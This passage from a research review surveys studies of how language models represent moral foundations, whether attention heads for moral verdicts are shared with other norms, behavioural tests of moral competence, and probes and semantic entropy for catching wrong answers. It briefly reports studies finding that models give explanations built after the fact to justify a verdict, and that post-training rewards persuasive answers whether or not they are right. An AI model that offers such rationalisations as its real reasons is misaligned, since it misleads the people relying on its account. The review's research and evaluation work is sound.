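Base models already show the pattern, so Yu and colleagues conclude that it comes from predicting text and that post-training only rearranges it. After post-training, the distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, while the distances for all five foundations fell in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of layers where the vectors ranked the posts backwards also fell from 33% to 4%.

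Some of the five foundations are more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, at distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the models, although the theory groups fairness with care.

Yu and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors into smaller parts, called features. For each foundation, they selected the ten features closest in direction to its vector. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web passages that activated it most, and people checked the descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Several features look more like topics than moral concerns. For example, one feature listed under authority responds to mentions of government and national leaders, which can appear in texts that raise no moral question.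 The search produced no confident description of any loyalty feature.

Finally, they steered the models as they answered a psychological questionnaire about moral foundations, with ratings from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching score rose steadily with steering strength in at least one layer. The maximum strength was 20% of the usual length of the hidden state. At the reported slopes, steering at this strength raises a score by about 0.28 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.08 in its base version and 0.52 in the post-trained Mistral-7B. It lowered scores on a general-knowledge exam by at most 2.25 percentage points. Steering with the ten selected features had a larger effect than steering with the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases.

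These shifts show that the vectors can affect moral answers, though the researchers again picked the most responsive layer for each foundation. The scores would also rise if steering made a model rate any statement higher. That explanation is less likely because, when Yu and colleagues steered along the difference between foundations, the models' answers about their political views shifted as research on people would predict, with the binding foundations going together with conservatism.

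### How the foundations relate to one another

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how three base models from the OLMo family, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, relate moral foundations such as care and loyalty. He trained six probes, one per foundation including liberty, to separate moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The probes would point in the same direction if a model had only a general signal for moral content, and would be at right angles if it treated the foundations as unrelated.

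The six moral probes had a mean cosine of 0.26 with one another, so they differed but had something in common. Six non-moral probes built the same way, for properties such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had a mean cosine of only 0.013. In another control, the non-moral probes all used a single set of neutral sentences instead of matched ones. Their mean cosine rose to 0.53 because each probe partly learned to detect that set, which shows how easily the design can produce a shared component.

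The shared component may reflect emotional charge rather than moral content, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two. Ying and colleagues also showed, using truth probes, that the ordinary cosine is an imperfect measure of similarity, so a cosine of 0.26 doesn't show how similarly two moral probes would score the same text.

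The shared component formed early in training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the mean cosine was 0.06 before training, peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps and fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The probes' accuracy rose from chance to 97% over the same early period. Base models seem to learn at least the vocabulary and settings of moral talk quickly, without any human ratings.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the division into individualizing and binding foundations. The test was very weak, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even a perfect match with the theory would have given a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The most consistent grouping he found put care with sanctity, whereas Yu and colleagues found both relatively isolated from the other foundations. The two studies used different models, sentences and measures, and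 their disagreement suggests that the relationships researchers find among moral foundations depend heavily on these choices.

He also wrote probes for dilemmas, using 300 scenarios in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. For each pair of foundations, he trained a probe to tell the dilemmas from neutral text, then measured how much of its direction lay in the plane of the two foundation directions:

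S = squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto that plane

The dilemma direction has length 1, so S runs from 0 to 1. S averaged 0.118 for the right pair of foundations and 0.044 for pairs that shared no foundation with the dilemma. The two foundations contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension rather than a verdict that resolves it.

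The result doesn't support a claim that strong. He trained the probes to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, not to detect which side the model favours, so a text that mentions suffering and rules equally would give a balanced direction whichever side that was. About 88% of the direction lies outside the plane. He attributes this remainder to features of moral conflict in some passages and to the difference between storytelling and plain statements in others.

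The study as a whole has other limits. It has one author, and he tested only one family of small models. Each foundation's probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, though it had 2,049 parameters even in the smallest model. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the pairs from hand-written examples. The author also computed directions from 30 scenes that psychologists had written and tested, and these agreed only loosely with the originals, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. He tried removing and adding the directions too, but did not test random directions for comparison, and he calls this causal evidence preliminary.

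### Moral content, any judgement, or the word "morally"

A model component that responds to the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might be responding to the moral topic, the request for a judgement of somebody's conduct, or the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Liuwen Yu and Magnini (2026) set out to separate these possibilities. They studied 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half base models and half post-trained.

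Liga and colleagues first searched for attention heads that affect moral verdicts, comparing 73 pairs of moral prompts with 32 pairs on neutral matters such as the weather in Paris. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. This was probably because the neutral pairs differed in wording and in the answers they called for, rather than because most heads specialise in morality. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the moral pairs with other judgements of conduct in the same wording. They tested the ten heads with the largest differences in each model on new pairs with better controls.

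The two versions of each new pair differ by one to three tokens, and one version is better by some standard.

| Standard | Better version | Change that makes it worse | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking | 80 |
| Prudential | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding | 22 |
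| Aesthetic | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

Prudential pairs concern a person's own interests, and epistemic pairs concern the quality of evidence or reasoning. The descriptive pairs judge nobody's conduct.

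### One pair through the experiment

Five annotators, who didn't know which category the researchers intended, chose the better version of each pair and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference had to do with each standard, including morality. A moral pair was kept if at least four annotators preferred the intended version, at least four saw the difference as moral, and the median moral rating was at least 2. Similar rules applied to the other pairs, and 227 of 242 pairs were kept. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

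The model then receives "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and, separately, the same text with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". Each prompt begins with two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, to make a verdict more likely as the next word. The researchers add up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtract those of 14 negative ones. Suppose this gives 0.5 for comforting and −0.3 for mocking (these numbers, and those in the next table, are invented). The model's preference for comforting is then the difference, 0.8.

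Next, they run the mocking prompt again but replace the output of one attention head with its output on the comforting prompt. If the score rises from −0.3 to −0.2, that head has an effect of 0.1 on the pair. They repeat this for every head and compute

share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

They do the same for the other pairs, such as greeting or avoiding a host.

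| | Child | Host |
|---|---|---|
| All heads, summed effects | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The ten heads, summed effects | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Share of the ten heads | 30% | 30% |

All the heads, including these ten, have twice the effect on the pair about the child as on the other pair. The ten heads' share of the total effect is therefore the same for both pairs. The ratio of the moral share to the etiquette share is 1, so these heads show no special connection with morality.

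Finally, the researchers remove the word "morally", so that the prompt ends in "is", and repeat the procedure. If the ten heads respond to moral content, their share should be larger for moral pairs than for other norms, with or without the word. If they contribute to judgements of every kind, the ratio of the two shares should be about 1 in both cases. If they respond to the word itself, they should have little effect once it is removed.

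### The same heads for morals and manners

Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to count a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. Without the word, the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they weren't simply responding to it.

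The models' preferences also depend on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by a median of 23% with the word and 18% without it. For the other norms, it fell by 28% and 21%.

The ten heads contributed somewhat more to judgements of conduct than to descriptive pairs about things. To find out why, Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads contributed the same share for these pairs as for judgements of conduct. The heads therefore seem to belong to a general mechanism for judging things good or bad, rather than one specific to judging conduct by norms.

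All these phrases came from the researchers, so they also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an established benchmark. Half were acceptable, such as training a huge dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Every model generally gave the acceptable scenarios higher scores. Removing the ten heads reduced the score gap between the two groups by a median of 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for removing ten random heads.

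The result holds less well when the answer contains no word of praise or blame. Liga and colleagues labelled the two versions of a pair "Option A" and "Option B" and had the models choose one. In only about half the models, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads.

The first search may have picked the wrong heads, so the researchers chose new heads on half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the word "morally", these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, while heads chosen in the same way for other norms favoured pairs for those norms by 1.01. Without the word, the ratios were 0.99 for moral pairs and 1.12 for the other norms. These results make a small set of specialist moral heads unlikely in these models, but they don't rule out a moral mechanism spread thinly over many heads.

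### What is specific to morality

The sparse autoencoder features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues examined these features with 14 autoencoders for seven of the models. When a sentence about the harvest ended in "is morally", the features were 70 to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. Removing the word from the moral phrases reduced activity to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level. Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence hardly activated the features, so they respond to the word mainly when it appears where the researchers read the hidden state. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between paired prompts, so the models may represent moral content that these features miss.

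The models usually identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples, then had them complete phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of" with words for the five standards. The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice in 81 to 92% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected by chance. Topic alone doesn't explain the distinction. Twenty-three pairs of phrases differ only in who is at risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral phrase in 90% of these pairs.

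This information has only a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, a direction in the hidden state makes moral words more likely. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, lowered the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11%. In seven of the eight models, preferences in the other pairs fell by less or not at all. The effect of the information could be larger if the models hold a second copy of it elsewhere.

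Steering had a more general effect. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from the better and worse versions of prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs, on subjects such as tents, hedges and statistics, without using the moral pairs. Adding this direction made all 14 models rate both versions of moral pairs, such as one about mocking a child, more favourably, by 40 to 240% of the original difference between the versions. It also raised the ratings of both versions of the non-moral pairs.

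### What the controls leave of moral structure

Yu and colleagues contrast a model that has a structured moral framework with one that performs "moral mimicry", reproducing the moral language of its training text. They take their vectors as evidence of a structured framework. But a model also needs such structure to mimic well. People write about betrayal and filth in different words and settings, and a program that predicts their writing has to distinguish them. The vectors show that the models aren't matching text blindly, but they don't show that the models do more than represent how people talk about morality.

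The finding that models distinguish moral concerns holds up well under the later controls. The seatbelt phrases are better evidence for it than the Reddit posts because the phrases barely differ in wording. But these results concern the difference between morality and other standards, not the differences among loyalty, authority and other moral concerns.

The claim that the foundations are separate units is much weaker. Subtracting averages yields five vectors for any five groups of scenes, even if the groups differ only in topic. Yu and colleagues say the separation favours pluralist theories of morality over theories based on harm alone, but they also rightly warn against reading their results as a direct test of moral foundations theory. Someone who thinks all moral judgement is based on harm would still expect a model to distinguish a story about a traitor from a story about a neglected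 child.

A change in moral verdicts isn't enough to show that a steering direction is moral, because a direction built from non-moral norms also changes them. Yu and colleagues' results on politics are more specific than a general shift towards approval, and nothing in the later study contradicts them. The team also found their features using ordinary scenes and compared these with breaches of convention, so the features don't necessarily detect the word "morally". Reblitz-Richardson used matched neutral sentences but no comparison with other norms, so part of the component the probes share could come from judgement in general.

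### Why shared machinery doesn't rule out understanding

If a model judges cruelty with the same attention heads as a forgotten tent, that doesn't show that it fails to understand morality. The psychologist Elliot Turiel held that moral judgement is a separate domain from convention, while Haidt and others treat it as one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. If Haidt is right, people also judge cruelty and rudeness with shared machinery, and they still understand why cruelty is wrong. Brain imaging has found overlapping activity for different moral concerns, with patterns that researchers can still tell apart, and studies of language models have found roughly the same.

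The ten heads may act only after earlier processing has identified what is wrong with the act. They could then produce the same output for different kinds of wrong, while the model's moral knowledge lies in the processing that leads to that output. Liga and colleagues say they can't tell exactly what each head computes. Removing all ten heads also leaves most of the models' preference intact. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes trained on geometry and geography could identify which moral verdict fitted an act, which also points to shared processing.

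None of this shows that the models understand morality. The annotators had to agree on nearly every pair, so the experiments can't distinguish sensitivity to moral reasons from accurate prediction of what most people would say. "Comforting" is also a more pleasant word than "mocking", so part of the preference could come from a mechanism that tracks how pleasant words are. The models are small by current standards, and the post-trained ones completed bare sentences instead of answering in a conversation, as they would for a user.

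The answers to the seatbelt phrases bear more directly on Marcus's charge that moral verdicts depend only on similar wording. The phrases for endangering a child and endangering oneself differ by a few words, but most people would consider the first act worse. Liga and colleagues tested the 14 models on such phrases with and without the word "morally". In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and wording, the model distinguished the better act from the worse more strongly when other people bore the consequences. The other 17 showed no clear difference.

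## Behavioural tests of moral judgement, and what checking a moral answer would take

Researchers can also study a model's moral judgement by asking it moral questions and examining its answers. This works even on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. But a model can give a good answer for bad reasons, and may then answer the next question badly.

### Moral performance and moral competence

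In February 2026, the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published an article in Nature on how to test language models for moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, the article distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

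The article describes three obstacles to testing models' moral judgement. The first, the facsimile problem, is that an answer may look like moral reasoning while reproducing patterns from the training text. That text includes well-known thought experiments and commentary on them, so a sensible answer to one of these is weak evidence of moral reasoning. The second, moral multidimensionality, is that a single decision depends on many considerations, whose importance varies with context. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. The third is pluralism, since moral standards vary across cultures and areas of life. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the article, models can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of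 a stable one.

Haas and colleagues propose exposing facsimiles with adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases designed to make the expected answer hard for a model to guess. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* explains that the case resembles incest on the surface but raises different moral considerations, so a model that treats the two alike may be reacting to words associated with a taboo. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of the case. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and hiding it from the son. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent.

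A model that fails to distinguish these cases has a problem, but it may also pass by using a shortcut that happens to work on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary many details of each question, both morally relevant and irrelevant, and to repeat it in different wordings and formats.

### Finding what matters in a case

Few earlier tests meet this standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference, such as the judgements of crowd workers. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and 3 tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis of its verdict. Almost all the papers used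 scenarios whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant details.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this last habit flatters the models. They gave 12 published scenarios to six models and to members of the public, who all had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. From these choices, Kilov and colleagues estimated a score β for each model on each task, where

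chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one = 1/(1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying the relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any task.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than people at identifying those features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = −0.35, or a 41% chance of being preferred), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21, or 45%) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14, or 47%). The other three did about as well as people. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in drawing conclusions.

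These results support the suspicion about ready-made scenarios, but the effects are modest. The second experiment also used different human respondents, and most of its raters came from the United Kingdom instead of North America. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best human answer to each scenario, so the models' answers were compared with better-than-average human ones. The raters often disagreed. On average, about 73% chose the more popular answer in a pair, but random choices would have produced a figure above 60%. They rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's, so either philosophers have no advantage in everyday dilemmas or lay raters don't recognise it.

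Lazar, who worked on both of these papers, has since defended a more favourable view. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Earlier work scored models' free-form answers against these lists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write such lists themselves.

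| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list (%) | Score of its free-form answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Models therefore seem to know many more of the relevant considerations than they mention in an answer. But the list from Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, did almost as well as those from the strongest models, so the test may reward long, general lists. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that organising considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability. MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully curated, so the result is compatible with the finding that some models miss what matters in a messier story.

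### Changing the details of a case

A simple way to test whether a model only imitates moral judgement is to change something morally irrelevant and see whether its answer changes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could shift when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't stand. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who report that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions.

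*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Eight models named the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases before and after three types of irrelevant change. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. Both sets of findings could be right, because a model might identify the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

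A model that always gave the same verdict would pass any test of this kind, so researchers also need to change things that matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for some benefit. They wrote up to three variants of each, which spelled out the benefit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. For each variant they measured

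shift = P(model breaks the rule in the variant) − P(model breaks the rule in the original)

Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged the results over 60 runs with different question formats and option orders, so that these couldn't explain the shift.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, personal closeness had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift their answers in similar ways. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes matched people's shifts better for benefits and suffering. These comparisons are rough because, with 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to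 reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 3 of the 18 correlations that Sauter and Schirmer list for the best-matching models reach that level.

It is also unclear which shifts are improvements. Spelling out a benefit that was already part of the story shouldn't sway someone who had taken it into account. Favouring one's own family may be proper loyalty or unfair partiality.

### Reasons that may not support the verdict

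Asking a model to reason in steps gives researchers more to examine. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of answers. Some of these changes are probably slight, since the leading theory typically received only about 35 points.

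Switching between moral theories needn't be a fault, since a sensible person may consider a promise first and then the consequences of keeping it. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues varied whether the models reasoned in steps and whether they had to stick to one theory. The models' answers matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could combine theories, but only 53% to 54% in the other three conditions.

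It is harder to establish whether the switches were justified. The scoring model gave the answers an average of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 17% of the answers had no switch and automatically received a 1, so the answers that did switch must have averaged only about 0.02. Yet human annotators found the switches logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. Because the scoring model and the annotators disagree so much, the low scores are poor evidence against the models.

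Even a well-organised explanation may not give the actual reason for a model's verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least some of the later explanations therefore seem to have been constructed to justify the answer rather than to describe how the model reached it.

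### Why high ratings don't verify advice

Some researchers have instead asked people how good a model's moral advice is. According to Zhu and Lazar, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times. He objects that people who speak of "moral expertise" are assuming an ability that nobody yet has a test for.

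Ratings depend on more than the quality of the advice. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written by people or by two early GPT-3.5 models. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns also affected their responses, though these features don't make an argument better or worse.

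Post-training also rewards answers that people rate highly, so we would expect a model's advice to get good ratings whether or not the model responds to the right considerations. Good ratings show that people find the advice convincing, but advice that is persuasive and wrong would also be rated highly.

### Which parts of a moral answer can be checked

Snoswell and colleagues think that, outside extreme cases, researchers should expect models to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of one another, and stop looking for a moral answer key. A reasonable adviser gives verdicts that fall within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons and stay consistent across similar cases, and any mistakes it makes are reasonable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions before deciding which values a model should have.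 These ideas suggest a way to check a single answer.

Suppose Dana has promised her friend Tom not to tell anyone that he is drinking again, and Tom's wife asks her whether he is. Dana asks a chatbot what to do. It replies that Tom drives his children to school after drinking, that a promise of secrecy isn't binding when keeping it endangers children, and that Dana must therefore tell his wife.

Dana can check the claim about driving as she would any other factual claim. If she never mentioned driving, the chatbot made it up. If she mentioned it only as a suspicion, a good adviser would have asked what she had seen.

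Dana can next check the logic. If the promise doesn't bind her, she is free to tell, but it doesn't follow that she must. That conclusion needs another premise, such as a duty to warn parents about serious danger to their children. Dana can find this gap without deciding whether the chatbot's principle about promises is correct. She can also check whether the chatbot applies the same principle to other cases, such as a doctor or priest who learns the secret in confidence.

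A good answer also treats reasonable disagreement fairly. If no one is in danger, some thoughtful people would keep the promise and others would tell Tom's wife. The answer should present both positions in terms their supporters would accept, and people who hold each view can judge whether it does. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models agree with people when most people agree with one another, but rely on a narrower set of values than people do when opinion is divided.

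That leaves the principle itself to check. Dana can test it against other cases, but only by using her own moral judgement, and no observation or document will confirm it. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a further fact to confirm. Checking therefore shows only that the conclusion follows if these facts are right and this principle is acceptable. Dana still has to decide whether to accept the principle, but she now knows what it is.

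### One dilemma in four variants

Checking how an adviser responds to changes requires more than one answer. The table starts from a version of Dana's dilemma in which Tom doesn't drive. The numbers are invented and show the share of runs in which each of two models advises Dana to tell.

| Version of the story | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1. Different names, and the two options in reverse order | 0.42 | 0.70 |
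| 2. Tom drives his children to school after drinking | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3. As in 2, but a reliable lock stops the car from starting if he has drunk | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4. Tom has told Dana that she may tell his wife, though the story is full of words such as "secret" and "betray" | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Model A's answers are evidence of competence. They barely move when only the names and the order change, rise when children are in danger, and fall again when the lock removes the danger. They also reflect Tom's permission despite the wording. Model B's answers are evidence against competence because they depend on the order of the options and seem to follow the mention of children and cars in variant 3 and the language of betrayal in variant 4. A test that used only the original and variant 2 would have given the two models identical results.

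Variant 3 also tests the reasons Model B gives. If Model B cited the danger to defend its advice in variant 2, that advice should have changed once the danger was gone. It didn't, so the danger probably didn't produce the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found this kind of evidence missing from all 69 papers.

The test requires some moral assumptions, though not a correct answer to the original dilemma. Someone who thinks that promises bind whatever the consequences would reject the expected change in variant 2. Almost everyone would accept the expected change in variant 4, because a person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Testers should put most weight on changes that people with rival moral theories would accept, and report the contested ones separately.

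Model A could still have learned a shortcut from similar stories. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* notes that tests that make irrelevant changes are better at detecting failure than at confirming success. Testing the model on many dilemmas about unrelated subjects, all written after its training, would provide stronger evidence.

### Whether people would pass

A student on Moore and Gottlieb's course asked whether humans could prove their own moral competence by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models. Many would struggle to do so. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves, and *A moral Turing test* reports that language models show this type of framing effect too. People's general values also predict their particular judgements poorly. In one study that MINT Lab describes, the values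 people endorsed in the abstract accounted for only 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 1% to 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

Some of these apparent failures may not be faults. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that the shortcuts behind human biases often serve people well, so removing them from a model wouldn't automatically improve its decisions.

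The objection is right that occasional failures don't prove a lack of competence. Haas and colleagues borrow their distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion. A fluent speaker can make a grammatical mistake, and a morally competent person can be swayed by the wording of a question. So it makes sense to give people and models the same cases, as both Kilov and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer did, instead of expecting perfect scores from models.

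This doesn't mean that anyone should trust a model's unchecked advice. If listing Dana's options in another order would have changed both a friend's answer and a chatbot's, she has reason to doubt both. They may also make different kinds of mistakes. Dana may know that her friend always sides with husbands and can allow for it, but she is unlikely to guess that a chatbot's advice depends on whether an option is called "(A)". The chatbot may also be advising millions of other people, and a flaw in it can mislead all of them in the same direction, whereas the prejudices of millions of different friends partly cancel out.

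## Using a model's internal signals to check its answers

Looking up every factual answer a model gives takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. Using a warning from the model itself would take far less time. Researchers have trained probes to predict a model's mistakes and to detect its lies, and they have measured how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. Each of these methods misses some errors, though not the same ones.

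### Probes trained on the model's own mistakes

Most truth probes judge a statement that an experimenter supplies, but Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on models' own answers. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions with known answers, let the models reply freely, and marked each reply right or wrong. They then trained a linear probe to predict the mark from the model's hidden state at one token.

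The choice of which token to probe made a large difference. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of the reply or the question. Orgad and colleagues had a language model pick out the answer words and probed the hidden state there. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the word that makes the reply right is "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for telling right replies from wrong ones. In the pronoun test, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to.

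| Signal | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, pronouns | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, pronouns | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its reply is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest score the model gave any answer token | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
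| Probe on the answer words | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested every probe on ten datasets and found that most scores stayed above 0.5, but they counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success. Someone using the probe on new questions wouldn't know to reverse it. Even with this generous scoring, the transferred probes rarely beat the token scores in the second row, which need no training. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. An organisation that wants to use a probe on legal questions therefore needs many legal answers that someone has already checked.

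### Measuring how much the answers vary

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls claims confabulations when they are both wrong and arbitrary, because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

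Simply counting different replies would overstate the uncertainty, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sample ten replies and group them by meaning. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised program judges. In the simplest version of the method, p is the share of replies in each group, and the semantic entropy is

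H = −Σ p log₂ p

The table applies this to invented answers to a question about the capital of Australia.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra 10 times | 0 bits |
| Canberra 7 times, Sydney 3 times | 0.88 bits |
| Sydney 4 times, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth twice each | 1.92 bits |
| Sydney 10 times | 0 bits |

The third row has the same proportions as a case in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), in which a very small model was asked one multiple-choice question five times and answered D, A, B, D and C. The first and last rows get the same score, although one answer is right and the other wrong.

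Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.79. A probe on the final hidden state averaged 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from another dataset. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no labelled examples. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. The grouping of answers by meaning can go wrong, however. In one case it separated replies that gave only a year from replies that gave the full date, and so indicated uncertainty where there was none.

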